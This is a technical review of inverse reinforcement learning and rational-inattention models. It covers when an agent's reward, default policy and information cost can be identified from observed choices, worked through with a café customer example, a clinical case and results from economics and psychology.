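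Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. They set the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. The estimate of β was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for carriers of a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpreted the higher values as less optimism about patients at greater risk, which fits medical knowledge. But they used the same reward for certainty in every group, so if clinicians think a firm diagnosis is worth more, or less, in a patient over 75, that difference can only appear in the learned parameters.

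They do check that the model predicts held-out decisions. Its score for precision and recall was 0.77, against 0.78 and 0.79 for two methods that learn only a reward (one of them alongside a model of the disease), and its probabilities were somewhat better calibrated. So the more interpretable description is nearly as accurate. But the check can't show whether the clinicians' values or their limits explain their decisions, because a model based on either predicts about equally well.

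### The price of a wrong assumption

The harm from a wrong assumption depends on which quantity is wrong. If the analyst knows the policy exactly and correctly assumes a uniform default, but uses an information cost of λ' when the true one is λ, her inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by λ'/λ, up to potential shaping. She still ranks policies correctly.

A wrong discount factor is worse than a wrong λ. In the earlier example of a stamp worth one unit, the customer prefers to eat soup today if γ = 0.9. If γ = 0.3, the reward gap is 0.39 − 0.3 = 0.09, and she prefers the sandwich. In their 2024 paper on partial identifiability and misspecification, Skalse and Abate work out, for the general case, how far an agent can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Under the standard models with random choice, the inferred reward remains reliable if λ is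 wrong, but not if the discount factor or the account of where actions lead is wrong.

That tolerance for a wrong λ assumes unlimited data and a reward that is free to rescale. Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when neither assumption holds. In small grid worlds, they simulated people giving a robot three kinds of feedback about the reward: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop the robot. The robot chose among 1,000 candidate rewards using five pieces of feedback. In separate conditions, it assumed λ = 1, knew the true λ, or estimated λ beforehand from people pursuing four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each.

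When the feedback was very noisy, the robot that estimated λ did much better than the one that assumed λ = 1, and about as well as the one that knew the true value. Setting λ too low, which assumes people are more precise than they are, did more harm than setting it too high, and Ghosal and colleagues prove why. If someone picks an option worth one unit less than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−1/λ). This bound is 0.37 at λ = 1 but only 0.00005 at λ = 0.1, so with λ set too low a single slip can all but rule out the true reward. Setting λ too high is safer because, if a person never slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any λ. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a high λ when no good estimate is available. They also report that fitting λ helped with real people.

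Their calibration still assumes a uniform default, so a habit can distort it. The customer in the earlier example has an 80/20 default and a true λ of 1. The analyst might calibrate on two known rewards, one favouring soup by one unit and the other favouring the sandwich by one unit. The customer picks the better dish 40% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, or 66% overall. With a uniform default, the best-fitting λ is about 1.5. If the analyst had used only the first reward, he would have concluded that she chooses at random.

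More recent work has improved the statistical guarantees without removing this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that ten times the data cuts the error bound to a tenth, whereas earlier guarantees required 100 times the data. This rate applies both to their reward estimate and to the gap between the learned behaviour and the best that the reward's features allow. The result holds even if no weighting of the features reproduces the agent's behaviour, but the estimate then converges on the best-fitting weights, which need not match the agent's true preferences however much data is used.

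A more flexible reward makes it harder for the analyst to notice that she has assumed the wrong default. If the reward has few features, they may be unable to reproduce the effect of a habit she left out of the default, and the model will mispredict some of the agent's choices however much data she collects. She will then know that something is wrong, but not whether it is the features, the default or the form of the cost. If the features are rich enough to express λ log π0, the reward reproduces the habit's effect exactly and the fit is perfect, so she gets no warning.

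## Second view: derive the default from the agent's own average behaviour

Some economists and psychologists derive the default instead of assuming it. If an agent could choose its default well, it would use its average pattern of action across all the states it faces. An observer who has watched the agent in those states can calculate that average, so the default is no longer a free parameter.

Suppose a café customer orders the sandwich rather than the soup on 90% of warm days and 70% of cold days, and that warm and cold days are equally common. Her default is her average, 80%. She orders the sandwich more often than that on warm days and less often on cold days, which implies that she prefers soup on cold days, even though she still orders the sandwich on most of them.

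### Why the average is the cheapest default

Let P(s) be the share of occasions on which state s occurs, and let P(a) = Σ_s P(s) π(a|s) be the agent's average probability of action a. The default π0(a) has to be the same in every state, because an agent that follows it uses no information about which state it is in. (If the default could vary with the state for free, the agent would set it equal to its policy and never incur a cost.) Multiplying and dividing by P(a) inside the logarithm splits the average departure into two parts:

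Σ_s P(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π0) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / P(a) ] + Σ_a P(a) log [ P(a) / π0(a) ]

The first part is the mutual information between state and action, I(S;A), which doesn't depend on π0. The second is the divergence of the agent's average behaviour P from its default π0, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So whatever policy the agent follows, the default that minimises their sum is the agent's own average behaviour.

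If the customer's default were even, her orders would have an information cost of 0.225 nats per lunch. With an 80/20 default, the same orders have an information cost of 0.032 nats. The extra 0.193 nats don't change what she eats. The best argument for this view is that any default other than the agent's average behaviour adds information cost without changing its choices, so an agent that has had time to adapt should have eliminated the excess.

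An agent that chooses both its policy and its default must have the best policy for its default and the best default for its policy. The one-step solution from earlier gives the first condition, and the split above gives the second:

π(a|s) = P(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s),  with P(a) = Σ_s P(s) π(a|s)

Here Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. P(a) now appears on both sides, so the default depends on the rewards, λ and how common each state is.

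### The same rule in economics and psychology

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive this rule without mentioning a default. Their agent starts with a prior belief about the payoffs of its actions and can study them before choosing, at a cost of λ per nat of expected reduction in uncertainty. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. An optimal agent never gathers information to distinguish cases in which it would take the same action, so each action it takes corresponds to a single posterior belief. The information it gathers about the state S therefore equals the information its action A carries about S, and the cost becomes λI(S;A).

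Matějka and McKay write the solution as a logit formula, the standard exponential rule for choice probabilities, with a weight added to each action's payoff. In this report's notation, the weight is λ log P(a). It depends on how promising the action looked beforehand and on the cost of information, not on what the action is worth today. The customer's lean toward sandwiches therefore comes from what she believed before she looked at the menu. She also averages over states according to how often she expects each to occur, so an observer can calculate her default from actual frequencies only if her beliefs match them.

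The uniform default is a special case that arises when the agent can't tell the actions apart in advance. Every action then has the same weight, and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit. This case applies to a visitor choosing between two dishes whose names mean nothing to her, but not to a regular customer.

Psychologists call the same theory policy compression. A policy that prescribes a different action in every state takes more memory to store than one that prescribes the same action everywhere. In *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, Gershman and Lai (2021) use I(S;A) to measure this memory and call it policy complexity. An agent that maximizes reward under a ceiling on complexity follows the rule above. The log P(a) term biases the agent toward the actions it takes most often, which gives a rational account of perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless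 of the state. On a graph of the most reward an agent can earn at each level of complexity, λ is the slope at the agent's operating point, or the extra reward it could earn per additional nat of complexity.

The agent can reach this default without solving the two equations. In Gershman and Lai's learning model, it keeps a running average of its own action probabilities and adjusts that average slightly after every choice. The laboratory evidence is mixed. The fitted adjustments were close to zero for most people in Gershman and Lai's data, but Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, report that people's choices are biased toward the actions they take often.

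### A worked case

Lai and Gershman illustrate the theory with a task that has three states and three actions. Action 1 earns the reward in two of the states, action 2 earns it in the third, and action 3 never does. To put numbers on it, let the reward be 1 and the states equally likely. The agent never takes action 3, because action 1 is at least as good in every state. Solving the two equations for the average probability of action 1 gives

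P(1) = (1 + 2k) / 3k,  where k = exp(1/λ) − 1

as long as this is below one. At λ = 1, P(1) is 0.86. In the third state the agent then takes action 1 about 69% of the time and action 2, the only one that pays, about 31% of the time. An agent with the same λ and a uniform default would take action 2 on 58% of occasions there and split the rest evenly between the two wrong actions.

For the first of these agents, action 1 is worse in the third state by 1. An analyst who assumed a uniform default would compare 69% with 31% and infer that it is better by 0.82. Subtracting the derived default's log odds, log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82, from 0.82 gives the correct value of −1.

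The example also shows that the agent's default changes with λ. P(1) is 0.72 at λ = 0.5 and 0.86 at λ = 1. Once λ passes 1.44, P(1) reaches one and the agent takes action 1 everywhere. An analyst who varies λ in this model but keeps the default fixed is describing an agent whose default is no longer optimal.

### Reading the reward from the receipts

Taking logarithms of the rule and rearranging gives the reward:

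r(s,a) = λ log [ π(a|s) / P(a) ] + λ log Z(s)

An observer who knows the policy and the frequency of each state can calculate the first term up to the unknown scale λ. The second term is the same for every action in a state, so it adds one unknown constant per state. Like a uniform default, the derived default determines 30 of the 41 unknown numbers in the ten-state example, leaving λ and the ten constants. When actions affect the next state, the left-hand side also includes that state's discounted value, and the ambiguity between present and future reward remains.

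The café customer's log odds of sandwich over soup are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 on warm days and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 on cold days. Subtracting the log odds of her default from each gives the reward gap in units of λ. In the third row, we assume she brought a stronger sandwich habit from somewhere else.

| Default | Sandwich share under the default | Reward gap on warm days | Reward gap on cold days |
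|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | +2.197 | +0.847 |
| Derived | 80% | +0.811 | −0.539 |
| Imported habit | 95% | −0.747 | −2.097 |

An assistant ordering on her behalf would bring her a sandwich every day under the first account, soup on cold days under the second and soup every day under the third. But in every row the gap is 1.350 higher on warm days than on cold days, because a default that is the same in every state cancels when we subtract one state's gap from another's.

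The derived default also has an advantage over the uniform one that doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose the café starts selling the same sandwich in two wrappers, and she picks between them at random. Each version then has half the sandwich's old probability in every state and half its old average probability, so the ratio π(a|s)/P(a) and the inferred reward don't change. Under a uniform default, the inferred reward of each version falls by λ log 2, or 0.69λ, relative to soup, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that she likes the sandwich less than before.

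Matějka and McKay make the corresponding point about prediction. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that, in the standard logit model, adding a copy of an option raises that option's total share. If a customer orders a sandwich and soup equally often, the model predicts that offering the same sandwich in a second wrapper will raise the sandwich's total share to two thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, the share stays at one half, provided the agent knows in advance that the two sandwiches are the same.

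### Why a perfect fit doesn't settle it

A policy that gives every action positive probability can never contradict the derived default, because some reward makes that policy optimal. One such reward is r(s,a) = λ log [π(a|s)/P(a)]. With this reward, Z(s) = Σ_a P(a) π(a|s)/P(a) = 1 in every state, and both equations hold. They are sufficient for an optimum because mutual information is a convex function of the policy. The derived default therefore fits such behaviour as perfectly as a uniform one does, and the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds.

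Those grounds matter because the derived default forces a conclusion about the customer's preferences. An average lies between its highest and lowest values, so with two options, an agent whose choices vary with the state must pick the sandwich more often than its average in some states and less often in others. The analyst will therefore always infer that it prefers the sandwich in the first group of states and soup in the second. The method cannot describe the ordinary customer in the table's first row, who likes the sandwich better every day, likes it most on warm days and sometimes orders soup because she isn't paying attention.

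The restriction is a theorem about the model. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that an agent with this information cost never takes an action if some other action is at least as good in every state and better in one. The proof is short. Dividing the equation for P(a) by P(a) shows that every action the agent takes must satisfy

Σ_s P(s) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s) = 1

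If the agent took the dominated action, this sum would equal one for that action and exceed one for the better action. A sum above one means the agent could do better by shifting its default toward that action, so it hasn't chosen its default well. Under this model, a dominated choice always means that the reward has been misread, never that the agent made a mistake.

The method also needs data from several states. If the analyst sees only one, the average is the policy itself and every estimated reward gap is zero. The earlier customer with the 80/20 default, who prefers soup by one unit, would look indifferent. Her default might still be her own average over many cafés, not just this one. The theory doesn't specify which states the average should cover. Arumugam and colleagues note that some papers fix the distribution of states in advance, while others use the one the agent's policy produces.

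### Actions the agent never takes

An action the agent never takes has a derived default of zero, so π(a|s)/P(a) is 0/0 and the formula cannot determine the action's reward. The analyst learns only that the sum above is at most one, which is a single inequality for the action across all states.

That inequality can be weak. In the three-state task at λ = 2, the agent always takes action 1, even though action 2 is better by a full unit in the third state. Since the agent takes only action 1, Z(s) is exp(r(s,1)/λ), and the sum for action 2 is

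( 2 exp(−1/2) + exp(1/2) ) / 3 = 0.95

Action 2 is worth taking a third of the time, but the information cost of working out when would exceed the gain. If action 2 were bad enough in the other two states, it could beat action 1 by up to λ log 3 (1.10λ) in the third state and the agent would still never take it. For a state that occurs one time in a thousand, the limit is λ log 1000 (6.9λ). An observer therefore learns least about actions that are valuable in rare circumstances, such as taking a medicine that the person has never needed.

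Caplin, Dean and Leahy show in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* (2019) that the agent in this model typically ignores many of its options and so never takes them. In principle, this can help to distinguish the model from one with a fixed default. If a fixed default gives every action positive probability, the agent will eventually take each of them, so an action with a true probability of zero would rule out such a default. In practice, the observer has only finite records and can't distinguish an action the agent never takes from one it takes very rarely.

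### Random tastes and other information costs

Fosgerau and colleagues explain that Kang's match between limited attention and randomly varying tastes also holds for the derived default. A random-utility model, in which each option's utility includes a random shock, gives the same choice probabilities as the derived-default agent if the shocks are Gumbel and we add λ log P(a) to each reward. Any option the agent never takes then has a utility of minus infinity.

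For the café customer, the added term moves the gaps from +0.811 and −0.539 to +2.197 and +0.847, which are the figures for a uniform default. The random-utility model and the rational-inattention model predict the same orders from her. An economist who fits the first would say that she usually likes the sandwich better on cold days but that her tastes fluctuate. One who fits the second would say that she likes soup better on cold days but doesn't check the weather carefully enough to act on it.

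Fosgerau and colleagues then show that the Gumbel distribution isn't special. Any joint distribution of shocks in a broad class has its own generalized measure of entropy, and an agent that pays for information by that measure makes the same choices as an agent with those shocks. Each measure replaces the probabilities p with a set of weights S(p). Rearranging their condition for the optimum, and putting λ back, gives

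r(s,a) = λ log [ S_a(π(·|s)) / S_a(P) ] + a constant for each state

The analyst still compares behaviour in one state with average behaviour, but the comparison now depends on the form of the cost. Setting S(p) = p gives the ordinary cost.

Their main example groups similar options into nests, where learning about one option also gives some information about the others. For example, a shopper who looks at one vegetable learns something about how fresh the rest are. They simulate five options whose values come from the same distribution, three in one nest and two in the other. Under the ordinary cost, the agent takes each option 20% of the time on average. When information is shared within nests, it takes each of the three about 22% of the time and each of the two about 17%. The options' values don't favour the larger nest, so this difference in average behaviour comes entirely from the cost.

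An analyst who assumes the wrong form of cost can get the sign of a preference wrong. Suppose a café sells tomato soup, lentil soup and a sandwich, which a customer orders on 40%, 20% and 40% of days on average. On cold days the shares are 35%, 28% and 37%. Under the ordinary cost, the reward gap between tomato soup and the sandwich on a cold day is λ log(0.35/0.37) = −0.06λ, since their averages are equal. Now put the soups in one nest, with Fosgerau and colleagues' nesting parameter at one half. The weight for tomato soup becomes the square root of its own share times the share of both soups, and the gap becomes

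λ { ½ log(0.35/0.40) + ½ log(0.63/0.60) − log(0.37/0.40) } = +0.04λ

The customer now prefers the tomato soup. Both gaps are small, but the data are identical and only the assumed cost has changed.

The equivalence holds only for a given prior over the states, as the published version (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit. The term λ log P(a) is part of the agent's solution, so it changes when the agent's circumstances change, whereas the utilities in a random-utility model stay fixed.

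The 2017 version includes an example with three equally likely states. One option is worth 2, 3 and 3 in the three states, and another is worth 3, 1 and 3. At λ = 1 the agent takes the second option 29% of the time. The example then adds a third option worth 2, 4 and 2, which complements the second because it is worth most in the state where the second is worth least. The agent now drops the first option and takes the second 51% of the time. As Matějka and McKay point out, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular in a random-utility model. The second option's rewards haven't changed, so an analyst would be wrong to read its larger share as a stronger preference.

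### A default that is only partly the agent's own

Shoppers sometimes buy an option that is worse in every respect, which the derived default rules out. They also tend to buy what is in front of them. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, explains both by separating two things that a person may have to learn. Someone buying health insurance may not know what each plan covers or how ill she will be. Engh compares the first problem to the Monty Hall game show, where the prizes are fixed but the contestant doesn't know which door hides which. Before learning anything, a shopper would pick each kind of product in proportion to its exposure, φ(a), which might be its share of the shelf or the screen.

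In Engh's model, the information cost is

λ [ η KL(P‖φ) + I(S;A) ]

where η, between zero and one, is the price of searching through the products relative to the price of learning about the state. These are the same two parts into which the cost of a fixed default split earlier, with φ as the default and η as a discount on the second part. At η = 1 the agent has the fixed default φ. At η = 0 it can move its default for free, and the derived default returns. In between, the choice rule is

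π(a|s) ∝ φ(a)^η P(a)^(1−η) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

so the default is a compromise between what the agent usually sees and what it usually does.

For any η above zero, the agent sometimes takes any product that has some exposure, including dominated ones. If two products have equal exposure and one is always worse by λ, the odds against the worse one are exp(1/η) to 1. The agent takes it 12% of the time at η = 0.5 and almost never at η = 0.1. Engh stresses that such an agent has picked a label without being sure what is behind it, and isn't deliberately choosing a bad product.

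A small change in η can reverse the café customer's inferred preference on cold days. Suppose the sandwich and the soup have equal space on the menu. The log odds of her default, sandwich over soup, are then 1.386(1 − η), and the reward gap on cold days is 0.847 − 1.386(1 − η) in units of λ. This gap is negative when η is below 0.39, which implies that she prefers the soup on cold days, and positive when η is higher. At η = 0.5, the inferred preference is for the sandwich on both kinds of day.

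A designer who controls exposure can help the agent without settling that question. Engh proves that shifting exposure toward what the agent already chooses makes the agent better off, whatever the rewards are. The agent could keep its old policy while searching less, and any change it then makes can only help. If the menu is split evenly and the customer orders the sandwich 80% of the time, giving the sandwich 65% of the exposure would cut the divergence of her choices from exposure from 0.193 to 0.054 nats.

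But the designer has to know the agent's actual starting point. If habit makes it 90/10 in favour of sandwiches, rather than the even split on the menu, the agent is already working to avoid sandwiches, and the helpful change is to make soup more prominent.

This brings back the original difficulty, because exposure in Engh's sense includes salience and placement, which an analyst may not be able to measure. Engh acknowledges that within a single market an unrestricted φ behaves much like a separate taste for each product, and that a change in η can offset a change in φ. Engh therefore infers η from how the odds between two existing products change when a third enters the market.

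## Third view: recover all three by changing the conditions

Engh's strategy of comparing choices under different conditions can in principle recover the reward, the default and the information cost together. The observer changes one thing about the agent's situation, keeps the rest the same, and sees how the behaviour changes.

The best argument for this approach is that the choice formula divides the reward by λ but not the default, so doubling λ halves the influence of reward and leaves the influence of the default unchanged. An analyst can use that difference without guessing what the agent's default is or assuming that it was well chosen. But she must assume that the agent's reward and default stay the same while she changes the conditions, and only evidence can show whether this is true of real agents.

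### Two settings with different consequences

On one earlier reading of the café receipts, with a uniform default and λ = 1, the customer prefers eating soup today by 0.51 but usually orders the sandwich to get the stamp. If that is right and the café stops giving stamps, her log odds of ordering the sandwich fall from 0.39 to −0.51, and her share of sandwich orders drops from about 60% to 37%. If she had never cared about the stamp, her orders wouldn't change. Changing one consequence of her choice therefore separates what she likes now from what she expects later.

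Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this to two agents, or one agent observed twice, with the same reward, a uniform default policy and a known λ, but different discount factors or transition dynamics. If the two problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant added to every reward.

The proof starts from Theorem 1, under which each possible value function corresponds to exactly one reward. Write π, v and γ for the policy, value function and discount factor in one setting, and put a tilde on each for the other. Because the reward is the same in both,

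λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')]

and therefore

λ log [ π(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ] = ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] − v(s) + γE[v(s')]

The observer knows the left-hand side for every state and action. With ten states and four actions, that gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. Once she has solved them, she can use Theorem 1 to recover the reward.

The equations are easiest to read when γ̃ = 0, because the second agent then ignores the future. Its log odds show the differences in immediate reward within each state. Any additional preference in the first agent's log odds must come from the states the actions lead to.

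Having more equations than unknowns isn't enough, since some equations may repeat others. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems value-distinguishing if the condition

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

forces at least one of the functions w and w̃ to be constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so a change to the reward that has this form in both settings is invisible in both. In a value-distinguishing pair, the only such changes are constants.

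Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a test that a computer can run. They write the equations as a matrix with a row for each state and action and a column for each unknown value. Two settings identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (the number of independent columns) is 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. In the ten-state example, the rank must be 19. They prove that the test is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition and extend it to any number of settings.

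Changing only the discount factor can be enough. An experimenter could lower it from 0.9 to 0.81 by giving the task a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step, with no further reward once it ends. Rolland and colleagues show that changing the discount factor alone works exactly when no function of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected next value under every action. A two-state task meets this condition if the agent can either stay in its current state or switch to the other. It fails the condition if both actions switch states, because the agent's choices then don't affect its future and so can't reveal how it values that future.

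A deadline can also replace a second setting, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's changing behaviour then identifies a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant. The observer must know the reward at the deadline, and the agent's actions must allow sufficiently varied routes through the states.

### Where the theorem gives less than it seems to

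Two settings that pass the rank test can still be of little practical use if they are nearly identical, because small errors in the estimated policies then become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking how close the equations are to repeating one another. Rolland and colleagues point out that the rank can also mislead, because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change it.

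Some parts of the reward remain hidden however many settings the observer studies. Rolland and colleagues consider state variables that evolve independently of everything else in the problem, including the agent's actions. Such variables are common in economics, and include weather, customer demand and stock prices. Suppose the café customer enjoys sunny days. That enjoyment adds the same expected reward to every policy, because no lunch order affects the weather, so her orders can't reveal it at any café.

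Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can make it easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues show that even the reward's additive constant may be recoverable if no combination of the features produces a constant reward. This result depends on having the right features.

### An unknown default survives every change of consequences

Theorem 2 assumes a uniform default. If the agent has some other default, the equation for log π in each setting becomes

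r(s,a) + λ log π0(a|s) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

When the observer equates the two settings, the reward cancels, and so does λ log π0 if the default is the same in both. The equations for v and ṽ are then those of Theorem 2, with the same solution and the same rank test. But when she substitutes v into Theorem 1's formula, she recovers r + λ log π0, which still includes the default.

The customer who lost her stamps has a reward gap of −0.51 only if her default is uniform. With an 80/20 default in favour of sandwiches, the same two sets of receipts give a gap of −0.51 − 1.39 = −1.90. Visiting more cafés with different loyalty schemes would not help, because the default cancels whenever two cafés are compared and returns in the same way when the reward gap is calculated.

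In the ten-state example, two settings provide 60 observed numbers, 30 from each policy. These determine only 39 combinations of reward and default, so the other 21 can be used to check whether any shared reward fits both policies. This check can't show whether the default is uniform, because a habit shared across both settings would fit the policies as well as a preference would.

The combination is enough to predict how the agent will behave in a third environment, as long as the default and λ stay the same. But if an assistant with no information cost mistook the combination for the reward, it would pursue the agent's habits as though they were goals.

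### Changing the bonus and the cost

To separate reward from default, the observer has to change something that affects one and not the other. Take a single choice between A and B, and let her add a known bonus to the reward of A. The log odds become

log odds of A = (gap + bonus)/λ + log odds of A under the default

A bonus reveals λ. If a bonus of one unit raises the log odds by 1, then λ is 1; if it raises them by 0.5, λ is 2. A bonus in dollars also sets the unit of reward, provided a dollar is worth the same to the agent throughout. This step assumes that the bonus doesn't change λ, which is false for an agent with a fixed capacity.

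The bonus doesn't separate the gap from the default, since neither changes. A change in λ does, because only the gap responds. The preference agent and the habit agent from the earlier two-option example both pick A 80% of the time at λ = 1, and the formula gives these shares of A in other conditions:

| Condition | Habit agent (default 90% A, prefers B) | Preference agent (default 50% A, prefers A) |
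|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no bonus | 80% | 80% |
| λ = 1, bonus of 1 | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| λ = 2, no bonus | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| λ = 2, bonus of 1 | 90.8% | 76.7% |
| λ = 0.5, no bonus | 64.0% | 94.1% |
| λ = 0.5, bonus of 1 | 92.9% | 99.2% |

The bonus at λ = 1 has the same effect on both agents, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Raising λ moves each agent toward its default, so the habit agent picks A more often and the preference agent picks it less often.

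The direction of that movement alone shows which option the agent prefers. Suppose an experimenter knows that a distraction raises the information cost, but not by how much. If the agent picks A more often when distracted, she can conclude, without estimating λ or the default policy, that it prefers B.

To recover the amounts as well, the observer crosses the two changes, recording choices at two costs with and without the bonus. That gives four log odds for four unknowns: the gap, the default and λ at each cost. For the habit agent, the log odds without a bonus are 1.386 in one cost condition and 1.792 in the other. The bonus raises them by 1 and by 0.5, so λ is 1 and then 2. The gap is

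(1.386 − 1.792) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.811

and the default log odds are 1.386 + 0.811 = 2.197, which is 90%.

If we plot the log odds against the bonus, each information cost gives a straight line with slope 1/λ. All the lines meet where the bonus cancels the gap, because the agent then has no reason to depart from its default, whatever the information cost. The bonus at that point is minus the gap, and the log odds are the default's. The habit agent's lines meet at a bonus of 0.811 and a share of 90%, and the preference agent's at −1.386 and 50%. A third cost lets the observer test the model, since three lines need not meet at one point, and a third bonus lets her test whether the lines are straight.

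These shares are exact, but an experimenter has to estimate them from observed choices. She would need about 350 choices at each value of λ for the difference between the habit agent's log odds at λ = 1 and λ = 2 to be twice its standard error. The preference agent's log odds change more, so she would need only about 90 choices at each value.

### Two costs when actions have consequences

The same idea works when actions affect later states. This follows from the equation for log π and the last step in the proof of Theorem 1. Suppose the agent faces one environment at two known costs, λ1 and λ2, with the same reward and default. At each cost i,

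r(s,a) = λi log [ πi(a|s) / π0(a|s) ] + vi(s) − γE[vi(s')]

Now suppose that a rival default π0′, with its own reward r′ and values vi′, fits both policies equally well. Let ui = vi′ − vi. Subtracting the original equation from the rival's gives

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = −λi log [ π0′(a|s) / π0(a|s) ] + ui(s) − γE[ui(s')]

The left-hand side is the same at both costs. Subtracting one cost's equation from the other's therefore removes the rewards, and with h = (u1 − u2)/(λ1 − λ2) the result is

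log [ π0′(a|s) / π0(a|s) ] = h(s) − γE[h(s')]

The rival is a policy, so its probabilities must sum to one in every state. Writing g = −h, that requirement becomes

exp g(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s) exp( γE[g(s')] )

This is equation (7) of Cao and colleagues, with the default in place of the observed policy. As in the proof of Theorem 1, its only solution is g = 0. The rival default therefore equals the true one, so perfect knowledge of behaviour at two known costs identifies the default.

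The reward is still not identified. When g is zero, u1 and u2 are the same function u, and the rival reward can differ from the true one by u(s) − γE[u(s')], the same freedom that Theorem 1 allows. A count of the unknowns agrees with this. The example has 40 unknown rewards and 30 unknown default numbers, and two policies provide 60 observed numbers, which leaves ten degrees of freedom, one for each state's value.

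To remove those ten, the observer has to change the dynamics or the discount factor as well. Since she now knows the default, she can subtract it, and Theorem 2 then gives the reward up to a constant. Changing the cost and the dynamics at the same time and recording only two policies isn't enough, because 60 observed numbers can't determine 69 unknowns, excluding the constant.

This assumes that she knows both costs, but she can learn them from bonuses here too. Suppose a known bonus changes the policy from π to πb while λ stays the same. If two different values of λ both fitted the change, the same subtraction would give log [πb/π] = h(s) − γE[h(s')] for some function h. Both policies sum to one, so h would again be zero and the bonus would have no effect. Any bonus that changes behaviour therefore identifies λ. Five records of behaviour are enough for the whole problem: one environment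 at two costs, each with and without a bonus, and a sufficiently different environment at either cost.

### Variation that markets supply

Economists can seldom set someone's information cost, so they look for circumstances that change it. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, divide an option's payoff into a part that people already know, such as its price, and a part that they can learn about only at an information cost. As in Matějka and McKay, the agents' default is derived, and it depends on the known payoff, λ and their prior belief about the unknown part.

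The agent settles on that default before learning the uncertain part of the payoff. The default therefore stays the same when the uncertain part varies between occasions, and it cancels when the log odds on two occasions are subtracted. Kristensen and Zhu obtain λ by dividing the difference between the two payoffs by this difference in log odds.

A change the agent knows about in advance doesn't work this way, as the earlier café customer shows. Her derived default is 80% sandwich, and at λ = 1 her reward gaps are +0.811 on warm days and −0.539 on cold ones. Suppose the café announces a discount that makes sandwiches worth 0.05 more to her. If her default stayed fixed, her sandwich share on warm days would rise from 90% to 90.4%. If she instead switches to the best default for the new price, solving the two equations again gives a default of 93% and a warm-day share of 97%. Her log odds rise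 by 1.20, and an analyst who attributed the whole rise to the discount would estimate λ at 0.04 instead of 1. So if the default is derived, the agent must not expect the bonus in the crossed design.

How much more Kristensen and Zhu can recover depends on whether people differ in ways the analyst can't observe and whether she knows their prior belief.

| What the analyst faces | Payoff people must learn about | Information cost | Payoff people already know | Prior belief |
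|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden differences, prior belief known | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered | Assumed |
| No hidden differences, prior belief unknown | Recovered | Recovered | Only with strong restrictions on its form | Recovered once the payoffs and cost are known |
| Hidden differences, prior belief partly known and otherwise correct | Recovered | Only the remainder, if she already knows part of it | Only with restrictions on its form | Assumed |
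| Hidden differences, prior belief unknown | Recovered | Only the remainder, if she already knows part of it | No result, unless beliefs are nearly right | No general result |

These results determine the quantities only up to a choice of zero and unit, and they hold only where people sometimes choose every option. They also require the analyst to know which observed characteristics affect the known payoff, which affect the uncertain payoff and which affect the cost. Kristensen and Zhu acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and leave open how to do without it. An experimenter makes a similar assumption when she trusts that she has changed only one thing. If a clearer menu makes the soup both easier to assess and more appetizing, it affects both the cost and a payoff, and the method no longer applies.

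*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) models choices in which the analyst never observes the payoff that people have to learn about. A worker deciding whether to accept an online task knows its wage, Z, but not how much she will like the work. Her payoff from accepting is α + δZ + Ω, where Ω is her taste for the work, with mean zero and variance one across workers. The task's description affects the cost of learning Ω.

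Wang holds the description fixed and follows the share of workers who accept as the wage rises. This share behaves like the cumulative distribution of a "switch point", which resembles the lowest wage a worker would accept. When information is free, switch points vary as much as tastes do. When it is expensive, workers decide mostly by the wage, and their switch points bunch together. If V is the variance of the switch points and C is the covariance between a switch point and the log odds of accepting at that wage, then

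δ²V + 2δλC = 1

for a positive δ. Where information is free, V reaches its maximum of 1/δ², which gives δ. The equation then gives λ for every other description, and a further step recovers the distribution of tastes.

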